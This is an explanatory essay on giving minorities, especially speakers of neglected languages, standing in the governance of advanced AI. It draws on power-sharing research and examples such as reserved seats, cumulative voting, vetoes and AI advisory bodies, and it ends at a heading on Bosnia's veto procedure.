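# Minority protections and representation in the governance of advanced AI

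## What it means for a minority to have standing in the governance of AI

Minority protections are rules that give groups too small to win by numbers alone a part in collective decisions. Countries with several peoples, languages or religions have long protected minorities through reserved seats in parliament, vetoes, regional self-government and rights that courts enforce. The governance of advanced AI consists of decisions about the most capable AI systems, chiefly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. These decisions include what goes into a system, what tests it must pass before release, who may use it and what it should refuse to do. Most people affected by these decisions have no formal part in them.

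A minority is a group, defined by ethnicity, language, religion, indigeneity, disability or shared views, that is too small to win a majority vote. Speakers of a small language are one example, and developers make a decision that affects them when they choose which languages to test a model in. Most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief, which covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, suggests sorting languages into tiers: full testing for a high-priority set, basic coverage for some others, and a minimum safety floor for languages with little digital material. The criteria for the top tier include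 speaker population and the availability of resources.

Governments have made similar choices. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which safety institutes and other official bodies from nine jurisdictions tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The organisers wanted a mix of well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, and the institutes had fluent speakers of those they picked. The ten languages included Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India took part, but not Hausa.

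A minority language may also gain little from being listed in a safety dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, warns that a dataset with "14 languages, 20,000 examples" can hold, for one poorly resourced language, a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single annotator. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for inclusion in safety benchmarks. This is practical, since testers can do little without text and annotators, but it risks leaving the languages with the least material until last.

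Suppose a developer has the budget to test its model in only ten languages, so it ranks the candidates by number of speakers and tests the top ten. Before each release, it invites speakers of the language ranked fortieth to give evidence, and they report that the model gives dangerous medical advice in their language. The staff agree that the problem is real but still test only the top ten. Because the evidence doesn't affect the ranking, the fortieth language is still untested after twenty releases, even though the developer held every consultation and everyone acted in good faith.

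These speakers are a user group, meaning people who share an interest because they use an AI system or are subject to its decisions, whether or not they share an identity. They lack standing, which is a recognised entitlement to take part in a decision, or to challenge it, that does not depend on the goodwill of those in charge. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 do not give them standing. The commitments promise collaboration on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, as reported in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. But they are voluntary, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes, so these speakers cannot demand that anyone keep them.

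### The arithmetic of persistent loss

A group that loses one vote may win the next, but a persistent minority loses repeatedly on the same kind of question because the majority's preferences are stable. Suppose 100 voters decide twenty questions by simple majority, and ten of them always vote together. If the other 90 vote the opposite way each time, the ten lose all twenty votes. They would still lose every vote if only 51 of the 90 consistently opposed them.

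Now suppose the other 90 voters form two blocs of 45. On each question, each bloc is equally likely to vote with the group or against it, regardless of how the other bloc votes. On average, both blocs will side with the group on five of the twenty questions and against it on another five. On the remaining ten, the blocs will split and the group's ten votes will decide the outcome. The group can therefore expect to win fifteen of the twenty questions, even though it still has ten votes.

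However, a group's record of being on the winning side can overstate its influence. If three blocs of 30 replace the two blocs of 45, the group is on the winning side about half the time but never decides the outcome, because any two blocs make 60 without it and one bloc plus the group makes only 40.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that majorities in a large and varied society are normally unstable, and that coalitions form over one issue and break up over the next. David Truman, another theorist of interest groups, stressed that people belong to many overlapping groups, so no single affiliation accounts for all their interests. A minority that cares intensely about one policy can also trade its votes on other matters for support from people who care less about it.

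Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, replies that this account fits interest groups but not what he calls marginalised ascriptive groups, which are communities based on inherited identities such as ethnicity or culture and partly excluded by the wider society. He takes the contrast from the political theorist Melissa Williams, who describes membership of such a group as "involuntary, immutable, and dichotomous", whereas people join and leave interest groups and belong to them by degrees. His main example is Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia, whose small numbers limit their influence over elected institutions. They sometimes win, as when the Native Title Act of 1993 gave them a limited legal means of protecting their traditional lands, but a political backlash followed and governments extinguished many of the rights.

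Dahl and Hobbs describe two different patterns of preference, and counting can show which one holds for a given group. Language communities probably show both. Speakers of neglected languages are allies in wanting developers to test more languages, but rivals over which language comes next. A speaker who also knows English can switch to it, so her membership is less fixed than Williams's terms suggest, but someone who speaks only a neglected language can't switch. Trading votes helps a group only when someone needs its votes, so it can't help a minority of ten against 90 united opponents.

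Majority rule still has a claim to fairness. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that, when there are two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Protections built into the vote give up some of these properties. Extra votes for a group treat voters unequally, and a supermajority requirement favours the status quo. Hobbs accepts the case for majority rule as the ordinary method, but objects that democracy means collective self-rule, and that where the same people always lose, only the majority is ruling itself.

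### Being heard, voting, blocking, self-rule and appeal

The weakest entitlement is a right to be heard. It changes the vote only if the speakers persuade somebody, and much of the participation offered in AI governance goes no further. In multi-stakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and experts all take part in decisions, with or without equal power. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, find that power has been very unequal at the international AI summits held since 2023. They describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. The programme at New Delhi was more open than before, but civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke, when heads of state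 and senior executives were in the hall. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues are interested parties, since they ran a side event at the summit and want a larger role for groups like theirs, but the exclusion they report is specific and easy to check.

A vote has more influence where alliances shift, but none against a stable majority. In the example, ten voters with full voting rights faced such a majority and lost twenty times.

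A veto can change the outcome even then. If it covers all twenty questions, the group can stop all twenty decisions, though it cannot pass any of its own. Speakers of the fortieth language could use a veto over the test plan to hold up a release until the developer added their language. This would be bargaining, and if it failed, everyone waiting for the model would face the delay.

Self-government lets a minority decide some questions without a common vote. Suppose a group would be outvoted on all twenty questions before a governing body, but five of them concern only its own affairs. If it decides those five alone, it gets its way on them and still loses the other fifteen. A language community, for example, might write the safety tests for its own language and set the pass mark, but have no say over what the model costs or where the company sells it.

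An appeal comes after a decision and requires a rule that the decision broke and someone outside with the power to overturn it. If no rule requires testing a model in a language, speakers of that language have no grounds for appeal, however badly the model works for them.

### Lijphart's four elements and the three types of power-sharing

Political scientists have studied combinations of these entitlements for over half a century. Arend Lijphart, working first from the Netherlands and other small European democracies, gave the name consociational democracy to a system in which the leaders of a divided society's main groups govern together. He identified four elements:

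- a grand coalition, in which those leaders share the government;
- a mutual veto, which lets each group block decisions that threaten it;
- proportionality, so that a group with 30 per cent of the people holds about 30 per cent of the posts;
- segmental autonomy, which leaves each group to run its own affairs, through a federal system for example.

Proportional representation alone would not have protected the ten voters. They would hold a tenth of the seats and still be outvoted in the chamber, as they were in the electorate, which is one reason Lijphart's scheme also includes a veto and self-rule.

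Lijphart held that the four elements tend to occur together and strengthen one another. Strøm, Gates and colleagues tested a different grouping in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*. They define power-sharing as a fundamental agreement that lets a broad set of actors take part in political decisions, and they recorded 19 indicators of it in 180 states from 1975 to 2010. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies which measures tend to rise and fall together, they found three clusters of indicators.

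Inclusive power-sharing puts several groups inside the same decision-making body. Lebanon, for example, reserves the office of president for a Maronite Christian, prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and speaker of parliament for a Shia Muslim. The closest equivalent at the AI summits was the Paris meeting's steering committee, which included several kinds of stakeholders, with what Hickok and colleagues call variable impact.

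Dispersive power-sharing divides authority so that each group or territory decides some matters for itself. Canada gives Quebec, its mainly French-speaking province, wider powers than the other provinces. In the ten-language test of AI models, each participating institute judged the answers in one to three languages, and where a human annotator disagreed with the automated judge, the annotator's verdict counted. This divided authority by language, though the institutes were accountable to governments and not to the speakers. Strøm and colleagues measured only territorial forms of dispersive power-sharing. Speakers of one language may live in many countries, so power-sharing in AI governance will often have to divide authority on some basis other than territory.

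Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in power may do. For example, Germany's constitution protects religious practice, and its constitutional court can strike down a law that violates this protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests a safety floor for poorly resourced languages. The suggestion isn't binding, but the floor would work in the same way if developers could not waive it.

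The correlations between the three types are weak, so a state with reserved seats may well lack strong courts. Lijphart's first element, the grand coalition, fits the types least well. Grand coalitions and unity governments score 0.12 on the inclusive factor, compared with 0.77 for reserved executive posts and 0.69 for reserved seats, where 1 would mean that an indicator moves in perfect step with its cluster. Lijphart's list also has no counterpart to the constraining type, which includes protected rights and independent courts. These are patterns among states, mostly in their written rules, and practice can differ. Switzerland has long shared power with few formal provisions, while Lebanon's detailed provisions lapsed when central authority collapsed in the 1980s. AI institutions may not cluster in the same way, but the weak correlations are a reason to check for each protection separately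 rather than infer a right of appeal from a seat on an advisory panel.

### Who decides about AI, and how a company differs from a state

Developers make the decisions closest to the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September 2026 reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house, that outside testers gave input on its launch decision, and that output quality varies by language. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies that offer access schemes to researchers choose their own evaluators. Regulators set legal duties, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Summits produce declarations and voluntary commitments. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, and the next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. The United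 Nations is setting up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

AI companies differ from states in ways that limit how far evidence from states applies to them. Citizens elect their government and cannot easily leave its territory, whereas a company's users can leave but do not elect its owners or directors. Because users usually have no vote, a minority of them loses out when the company sets budgets or rankings to keep the business of a larger group.

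The incentives differ too. Where power-sharing in states works, it often does so by giving every party that could wreck the peace enough reason to cooperate. Strøm and colleagues name secession and armed violence among such a party's alternatives. A user group's usual alternative is to take its custom elsewhere, which gives it leverage in proportion to its spending, not its numbers or need. Even well-paying customers gain little by leaving if every rival neglects their language too. And some of the people a model affects are not customers at all. When a government office uses a model to assess benefit claims, the office, not the claimant, can change supplier.

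## Reserved seats and who counts as a group

A reserved seat is a place on a decision-making body that only members or nominees of a particular group may fill. A benefit claimant cannot choose a different model from the one a government office uses, but a reserved seat could give her a representative on the board that approves it. Whoever creates reserved seats must decide which groups get them, how many each group gets, who selects the holders and who the holders answer to.

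### Which groups get seats

Corporate power-sharing names the protected groups in the rules. Belgium's constitution, for example, divides federal ministerial posts equally between the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities. Liberal power-sharing protects whichever groups gain enough support, without naming them. Between 1993 and 1995, South Africa's rules brought every party above a 5 per cent electoral threshold into the executive, whoever had voted for it. Juon and Bochsler's *The two faces of power-sharing* treats seats for regions as mainly corporate where regional borders follow ethnic settlement and as closer to liberal where the borders cut across it, as in Nigeria.

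Reserving seats on an AI company's board for speakers of poorly resourced languages, disabled users and Indigenous peoples would be a corporate approach, while giving a seat to any coalition backed by 5 per cent of users would be a liberal one.

Naming a group in the rules makes it possible to give it more seats than its share of the population would. Burundi does this for the Tutsi, as Stojanović (2018) explains in *Political marginalization of "Others" in consociational regimes*. The Tutsi are about 14 per cent of the population and the Hutu about 85 per cent, but the 2005 constitution sets the Tutsi share of both the cabinet and the first chamber of parliament at 40 per cent. Lijphart listed seven advantages of letting groups define themselves and saw only one genuine drawback, that it rules out giving a group extra seats in this way.

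A list of groups also leaves people out. Stojanović studied six places with corporate rules: Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol, an Italian province with German, Italian and Ladin speakers. In all six he found citizens who belonged to none of the main groups, whom he calls Others. Some come from small communities such as Bosnia's Roma, some have parents from two different groups, some are naturalised immigrants, and some reject ethnic labels altogether. In South Tyrol, those who rejected labels became known as ethnic objectors, and the province barred them from standing for office if they would not affiliate with one of its three language groups.

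Bosnia reserves every place in its three-member presidency and in the second chamber of its parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In the 2013 census, 3.7 per cent of the population belonged to none of these groups. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, belong to this remainder, known as Others. They challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2009. There were serious arguments for the rule. It dated from the 1995 agreement that ended a war, and it covered only two institutions. Others could sit in the first chamber and the cabinet, and one foreign minister had a Jewish background. A candidate could even declare herself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb solely to stand for office.

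The court accepted that restoring peace had been a legitimate aim, but held that total exclusion was no longer justified once the country had made progress and other ways of sharing power existed. In 2014 it reached the same conclusion for Azra Zornić, who declared no ethnicity and described herself simply as a citizen. Declaring a group to qualify for office may help an individual candidate, but it still leaves Roma and Jews without representatives in those institutions.

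Exclusion can also be partial. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly may register as Others, but on some key laws their votes count for less than those of registered nationalists and unionists. Voters therefore have a reason to elect nationalists or unionists, whose votes are more likely to settle the result.

Lengthening the list helps some small groups but still leaves others out. Lebanon divides its 128 parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims, then subdivides each half by religious community. Alawites have two seats, and Protestants and Armenian Catholics have one each, but only 11 of the 18 legally recognised religious communities have reserved seats. Burundi guarantees three deputies and three senators to the Twa, who are about 1 per cent of the population, but none to the Ganwa, who regard themselves as descendants of the country's royal families and asked to be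 included in the quotas after the peace agreement.

These cases don't show whether the smallest groups would have fared better with no power-sharing at all. Andreas Juon tested this in *Minorities overlooked* (2019), using data on individual ethnic groups. Under ethnically based power-sharing, he found what he calls an exclusion-amid-inclusion dilemma, in which rules that help larger minorities leave very small ones more marginal than they would be in a country that mandates no inclusion. He found no such dilemma under liberal power-sharing, which raised the political status of all minorities equally, though by less. Larger minorities therefore have good reason to prefer a list, which the smallest have good reason to oppose.

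The same thing could happen with languages. If a developer gave seats to speakers of ten named minority languages, its staff might assume that those ten people spoke for all neglected languages, and speakers of the others would find it harder to be heard than before. This is a conjecture, since Juon studied ethnic groups in states, but it is a reason to ask which groups are missing from a board before praising its diversity.

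Juon and Bochsler studied how the choice affects democracy in the country as a whole. They coded the constitutional rules of 138 ethnically diverse countries between 1945 and 2016 and compared them with a narrow measure of democracy based on open and competitive elections. Liberal power-sharing had a strong positive effect, while the corporate type had mixed or negative effects. The findings held when they used instrumental variables, a statistical technique for separating a rule's effect from the circumstances that led a country to adopt it. They argue that fixed quotas protect established leaders from competition and force newcomers to seek constitutional change. However, each country's score is an average across its minorities, weighted by population, so a country can score highly while ignoring a group of a few thousand people.

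The same researchers found more favourable results in a study of 70 democracies between 1990 and 2016, *Power-sharing and the quality of democracy* (Bochsler and Juon, 2021). Power-sharing was associated with better representation of diverse socio-economic groups, stronger formal rights and more political checks and balances, although the researchers had expected it to favour the main ethnic groups at the expense of women, poorer people and very small minorities. Most of the faults that country experts had described were no worse than in majoritarian democracies, but the public was somewhat more passive and outside control of the government was limited. The study covers only countries that were already democracies, so it leaves out places where power-sharing failed to produce one, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

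Few AI bodies hold elections, so neither study applies to them directly. They probably face the same difficulty with newcomers, though, because offices and firms keep finding new uses for models, and each new use affects people an older list would leave out.

### How many seats

Suppose an AI developer's nine-member board decides by simple majority and reserves one seat for speakers of neglected languages. The holder's vote is decisive only when the other eight members split 4 to 4. If each of the eight votes for or against at random, 70 of the 256 equally likely vote patterns are even splits, so the reserved seat is decisive 27 per cent of the time. If five of the eight always vote together, the reserved seat is never decisive.

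The table extends the calculation to groups with two, three or four seats whose holders always vote together. The third column shows the results if each of the other members independently has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, which is closer to a board whose members broadly agree.

| Reserved seats | Decisive if the others vote at random | Decisive if each other member is 70% likely to vote yes | Decisive if five others vote as a bloc |
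|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 32% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 83% | 0% |

A second seat therefore doubles the group's influence, or slightly more than doubles it, as long as the rest of the board is divided. If five of the nine members vote as a bloc, the group has no influence over the result even if it holds the other four seats. The group then needs a voting threshold above a simple majority, or a veto. Burundi combines its quotas with such thresholds, which is why 14 per cent of the population can block laws there.

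Designers can also give a group different shares in different bodies. Dutch speakers make up only about 15 per cent of the population of the Brussels region. Their share of seats in its parliament is roughly proportional, at 17 of 89 (19 per cent), but they are nearly equal to French speakers in its government, where each group holds two ministerial posts and the head of government is a French speaker.

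Besides voting, the holder of a seat can read the papers, question staff and try to persuade colleagues before they vote. On an advisory body, members can do little more than that, so the percentages in the table overstate what a seat is worth.

### Who selects the holders, and to whom they answer

Belgium's German speakers number about 77,000, less than 1 per cent of the population, and have one guaranteed seat in the Senate. Their regional parliament nominates one of its members as senator, who therefore answers to an assembly that the community elects. Separate electoral registers, such as those Moravia introduced for Czechs and Germans in 1905, go further by letting the members of each group choose their representatives directly.

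Burundi's system makes deputies answer to voters outside their own ethnic group. Parties submit fixed lists of candidates, and no more than two of any three consecutive names may belong to the same ethnic group. A party with mostly Hutu supporters typically places a Tutsi second or third. A Tutsi deputy elected this way owes her seat to the party's leaders and its Hutu voters. This encourages parties to appeal across the ethnic divide, but it makes her a weaker advocate for Tutsi if their interests conflict with those of Hutu. Some Hutu politicians have stood as Tutsi to benefit from the quota, and although their neighbours knew, there was no legal way to punish them.

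User groups would be even easier to impersonate or misjudge. A board could check whether a candidate speaks Hausa, but it couldn't infer from her fluency that other Hausa speakers trusted her. If the company picked the representative itself, it might well pick someone agreeable. An election or a nomination by community organisations would give her a mandate, though the company would have to decide which organisations count.

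A representative whom the group did choose can still lose its trust. Fraenkel (2020), in *The ‘Uncle Tom’ dilemma*, points out that cabinets with mandatory power-sharing usually go on deciding by majority unless the minority has a veto. Minority ministers then share responsibility for decisions that they could not change, and their own supporters may come to see them as serving the other side. (The title uses an American insult for a Black person who is thought too deferential to white people.)

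Fraenkel's opening example is Zimbabwe. After the disputed presidential election of 2008, South African mediators pressed the opposition Movement for Democratic Change to join a government with President Robert Mugabe's party. The opposition received 16 of the 31 places on the Council of Ministers and its leader became prime minister, but Mugabe kept the presidency. The opposition's reforms made no progress, and it later lost to Mugabe's party. Fraenkel regards the opposition as the rightful winner of the first round in 2008, so it was hardly a minority, yet even a majority of the places on the council did not give it control of the state. But Fraenkel chose his five countries to explore the dilemma, so they don't show how often it occurs.

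Confidentiality would make the dilemma worse in an AI company. Suppose a language community's representative on a release board votes against a launch and loses, but has signed a confidentiality agreement. Her community sees her name attached to a model that works badly in its language, and she cannot tell anyone that she opposed it. Publishing how members voted, or letting them publish dissents, would at least let the group judge its representative.

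### Cumulative voting, which names no group

Cumulative voting lets a minority win seats without anyone deciding in advance who the minorities are. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can spread them across candidates or give them all to one. The usual method for filling several seats gives each voter the same number of votes but allows only one per candidate, so a united majority of any size can win every seat.

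Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, explain when a united minority can be sure of a seat. In an election with m minority voters, M majority voters and K seats, cumulative voting gives each voter K votes. The minority can put all m × K of its votes on one candidate. To win every seat, the majority must divide its M × K votes among K candidates, so the weakest of them gets at most M votes. The minority candidate is sure to beat that candidate if m × K is greater than M, or equivalently if m is greater than M/K.

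In an election for nine seats under cumulative voting, the ten voters who lost all twenty votes to 90 united opponents could give one candidate 90 votes. The majority could also give each of its nine candidates 90 votes, so the result would be a tie. The minority would be certain to elect its candidate if there were a tenth seat, or if one majority voter joined it. In general, a united minority needs more than 1/(K + 1) of the voters to be sure of winning one of K seats, which means more than a quarter for three seats and more than a tenth for nine.

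The formula assumes that everybody votes, but people who expect to lose may not bother. Casella and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 208 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College in New York. Each election set four majority members against two or three minority members, with two or four seats to fill. Participants drew a random cost of voting between 0 and 100 and decided whether to pay it. Each member of a party earned 400 if the party won all the seats and 200 if it won half.

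Minority turnout was higher under cumulative voting in all four set-ups. According to the regression estimates, it rose by 24 percentage points when two minority members faced four opponents for two seats, but by only 6 or 7 points when three faced four opponents for four seats. Majority turnout stayed roughly constant in three set-ups, although the theory had predicted it would fall. The minority's share of the seats rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, more than doubling even where the gain was smallest, but it never reached half.

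Under cumulative voting, a minority that runs too many candidates can split its votes and win nothing. The experimenters removed this difficulty by fixing the best number of candidates for each party and dividing its votes equally among them, so participants only had to decide whether to vote. All participants also agreed with their party, which is not true of everyone in a real minority. In practice, party leaders have usually coordinated candidates and votes, as in Illinois, which elected its state house by cumulative voting from 1870 to 1980.

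Evidence from actual elections is consistent with this. Casella and colleagues cite a comparison of similar American local governments, which found minority turnout about 5 per cent higher in those that use cumulative voting. But places often adopt the system after a lawsuit over voting rights, so their minorities may already have been unusually active.

About a tenth of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, elect their boards by cumulative voting, so the method would be familiar to an AI company. The voters in those elections are shareholders, but if an AI company let its users elect some directors this way, a tenth of the voters acting together could be almost sure of winning one seat in nine. Speakers of any single neglected language would make up far less than a tenth. They would have to agree on a joint candidate with speakers of other neglected languages, with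 whom they also compete for the next place in the tests.

### Seats on AI panels, forums and councils

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who review the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how they are chosen. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality, employer or other affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.

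These rules guarantee at least 20 nationalities, since no more than two members can share one, and a co-chair from a developing country. The resolution also calls for geographical and gender balance among the 40 members but gives no numbers, so the Secretary-General must judge what is balanced. The resolution's criteria do not include language, indigeneity or disability.

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The United States complained that the UN chose the members in a "nontransparent way". Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Their term began in February 2026.

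All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they represent neither their governments nor any group. That suits a scientific panel, whose conclusions would lose credibility if members had to defend a constituency. Membership still matters, because the panel can only summarise existing research, and according to its preliminary report, evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. Members who know the research from elsewhere could help to correct this, but the rules don't guarantee that the panel will include anyone from a particular language community.

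The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting with no membership. The resolution opens it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" for up to two days a year, and the first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Two co-chairs, again one from a developing and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write the summary. Governments are due to agree on common priorities after the second session, in New York in 2027. Civil society and other participants can contribute views, but the resolution describes the consultations on those priorities as intergovernmental, so only governments negotiate.

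Getting to Geneva is a separate obstacle, because the resolution encourages donors to pay for participants from developing countries but does not require them to. Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, argues that the Dialogue reaches organisations that already know how to take part in international meetings but misses groups such as the quilombola communities of Rio de Janeiro, whose members trace their origins to people who escaped slavery and who associate AI with surveillance. Chagas relies on community research in Brazil and the United States rather than attendance records, so the article explains why such groups would be absent but does not measure how many were. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Chagas would work through local leaders whom communities already trust, but accepts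 that these leaders may not be representative and also need to be accountable.

Article 67 of the European Union's AI Act sets up an advisory forum. The text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*, requires a balanced selection of members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Commission appoints the members, and chose 174 from more than 700 applicants for two-year terms, renewable once. The members elect their own co-chairs and vote on their rules of procedure.

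Five institutions have permanent places beside the 174: the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations (FRA, 2026). The law guarantees seats to these named institutions and some representation to civil society as a category, but the Commission decides which civil-society organisations take part. An association of deaf people or Roma can apply, but Article 67 gives it no remedy if the Commission chooses another organisation. FRA may raise the concerns of deaf people or Roma, but these groups don't choose its delegate.

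ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) calls the forum the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society. ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, has a staff member on the forum and so has an interest in it being seen as important. The forum's power is modest. It gives opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives.

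Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, launched in October 2026, guarantees no seats to groups and has published no promise of balance between them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members, including one who sits because of his office. The council will advise on adopting AI, building Canadian companies and infrastructure, safety, and protecting democracy, while ministers and their departments remain responsible for decisions. According to BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council*, the members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the head of a large pension investor, two founders of investment firms, a McKinsey adviser and a former national security adviser. Karadeglija's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that Carney will also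 help set the agenda.

Civil-society groups objected within weeks. AI by All's open letter of October 2026, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, notes that the announcement identifies no dedicated representation for Indigenous peoples, organised labour, disabled people or young people. Some members may belong to these groups, but none is there to represent them, and none would have to consult them before giving advice.

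The letter asks for a separate process for Indigenous peoples "on a Nation-to-Nation basis", which their governments would help design and which would respect the section of Canada's constitution that protects their rights. Those governments could then help choose the participants and hold them to account. For labour, disabled people, young people and several other groups, the letter asks for "meaningful representation", a looser demand that the government could meet by choosing the representatives itself. Neither change would make the council's advice binding.

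Canada has other advisory bodies, and a group missing from one may appear on another. ISED, the federal innovation department, has had an AI advisory council since 2019 and a separate group on safety. A council on AI and culture, announced in November 2026, includes members from Indigenous governance and from a consortium of minority-language media, as BetaKit reports in *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*. Two ministers chair it, and its members are unpaid, according to Droit-inc's *IA et culture* (2026). The government has promised to rotate the membership to bring in a wide range of expertise. Rotation may give more groups a turn, but it also lets ministers replace the representative of minority-language media with someone from another field.

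## Minority vetoes and special majorities

A veto lets a group block some decisions it would otherwise be outvoted on. A special majority, a threshold above half the votes, does the same if the group's opponents cannot reach that threshold. Both protect a minority by making decisions harder to pass, so both can also leave urgent problems unsolved.

### The parts of a veto

Anyone designing a veto has to decide who can trigger it, which subjects it covers, what happens once it is triggered, and who judges whether the group has used it properly. Triggering it may only delay the proposal while the two sides talk, or it may lead to a vote under a stricter rule, send the dispute to an arbitrator, or block the proposal. The table shows the choices behind three vetoes that are or were in use.

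| | Northern Ireland (before its 2022 reform) | Bosnia (state parliament) | Belgium (federal parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Any 30 members of the Assembly | Three of one people's five delegates in the upper house | Three-quarters of one language group in either chamber |
| Subjects | Almost any vote | Proposals "destructive" of a vital national interest | Bills that could seriously harm relations between the communities, except budgets and bills that already need a special majority |
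| What happens next | A vote that needs support from both communities | A vote that needs a majority of each people's delegates, or arbitration if another people objects | A pause of up to 30 days, then an ordinary vote |
| Who judges its use | Nobody | The Constitutional Court | The cabinet, which can only give an opinion |

A special majority needs no trigger and names no group. Ten voters in 100 can block a proposal by themselves only if it needs at least 91 votes, and then any other ten can block it too, including ten whom the system already serves well. If a nine-member board needs six votes to act, any four members can stop it, but three cannot. (Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, has a proportional veto principle that ties a group's blocking power to its size.)

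### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionists, who support the union with Britain, as nationalists, who favour a united Ireland, or as Others. Under the 1998 peace agreement, 30 members can sign a petition of concern, which replaces a simple majority vote with a cross-community one, as the Northern Ireland Office's *The Third Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2021) explains. A proposal then passes if it wins either a majority of all those voting and of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of all those voting and at least 40 per cent of each of those two groups.

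The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won 38 of the 108 seats in 2011, and Tonge (2016) reports the same number five years later. It therefore had enough members to sign a petition without help. It could also win the vote that followed, because it held 38 of the 56 unionist seats in 2011, which left the other unionists with only 32 per cent. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had 29 seats and was one signature short.

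The Northern Ireland Assembly counted 33 petitions of concern between 2007 and 2011, and 16 in the first two years of the next Assembly. That Assembly's total had reached 115 by the time it ended in 2016, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, so 99 of them came in its last three years. In Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), Professor Tonge tells British MPs that the petition "clearly was used as a veto" in this period, often by the DUP alone.

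The totals exaggerate how much legislation the petitions stopped. In the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Petitions of Concern*, the legal scholar Alex Schwartz points out that parties often tabled separate petitions against several clauses of the same bill, and that many petitions targeted motions with no legal effect. Of the 56 petitions tabled up to March 2013, 24 concerned legislation.

Many of the petitions had little to do with protecting one community from the other. In November 2015 a narrow majority backed a motion for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition defeated it. Other petitions dealt with planning reform and the rights of Travellers. Any 30 members could combine for any reason, so the only Green member was able to sign four petitions, some of them against welfare cuts.

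The Detail's *Petition of concern* reports that the Greens wanted to stop registering members by community and to take decisions by a two-thirds majority. If everyone in the 108-member Assembly voted, any 37 members could then have blocked a decision, so the DUP, with 38, could have blocked any decision without a petition.

In a 2020 deal, the parties promised to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. Petitioners would have to state their reasons, and a 14-day consideration period would follow. A 2022 Act also required signatures from at least two parties.

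Members tabled no petitions between January 2020 and January 2022, but the promise may not be the reason. A petition still needed 30 signatures after the Assembly shrank to 90 seats in 2017, and the DUP had won only 28 seats, so it could no longer table one alone. It could still block decisions more forcefully by bringing down the government, as it did in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trading rules. Power-sharing did not resume until early 2024.

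### Bosnia's vital national interest procedure

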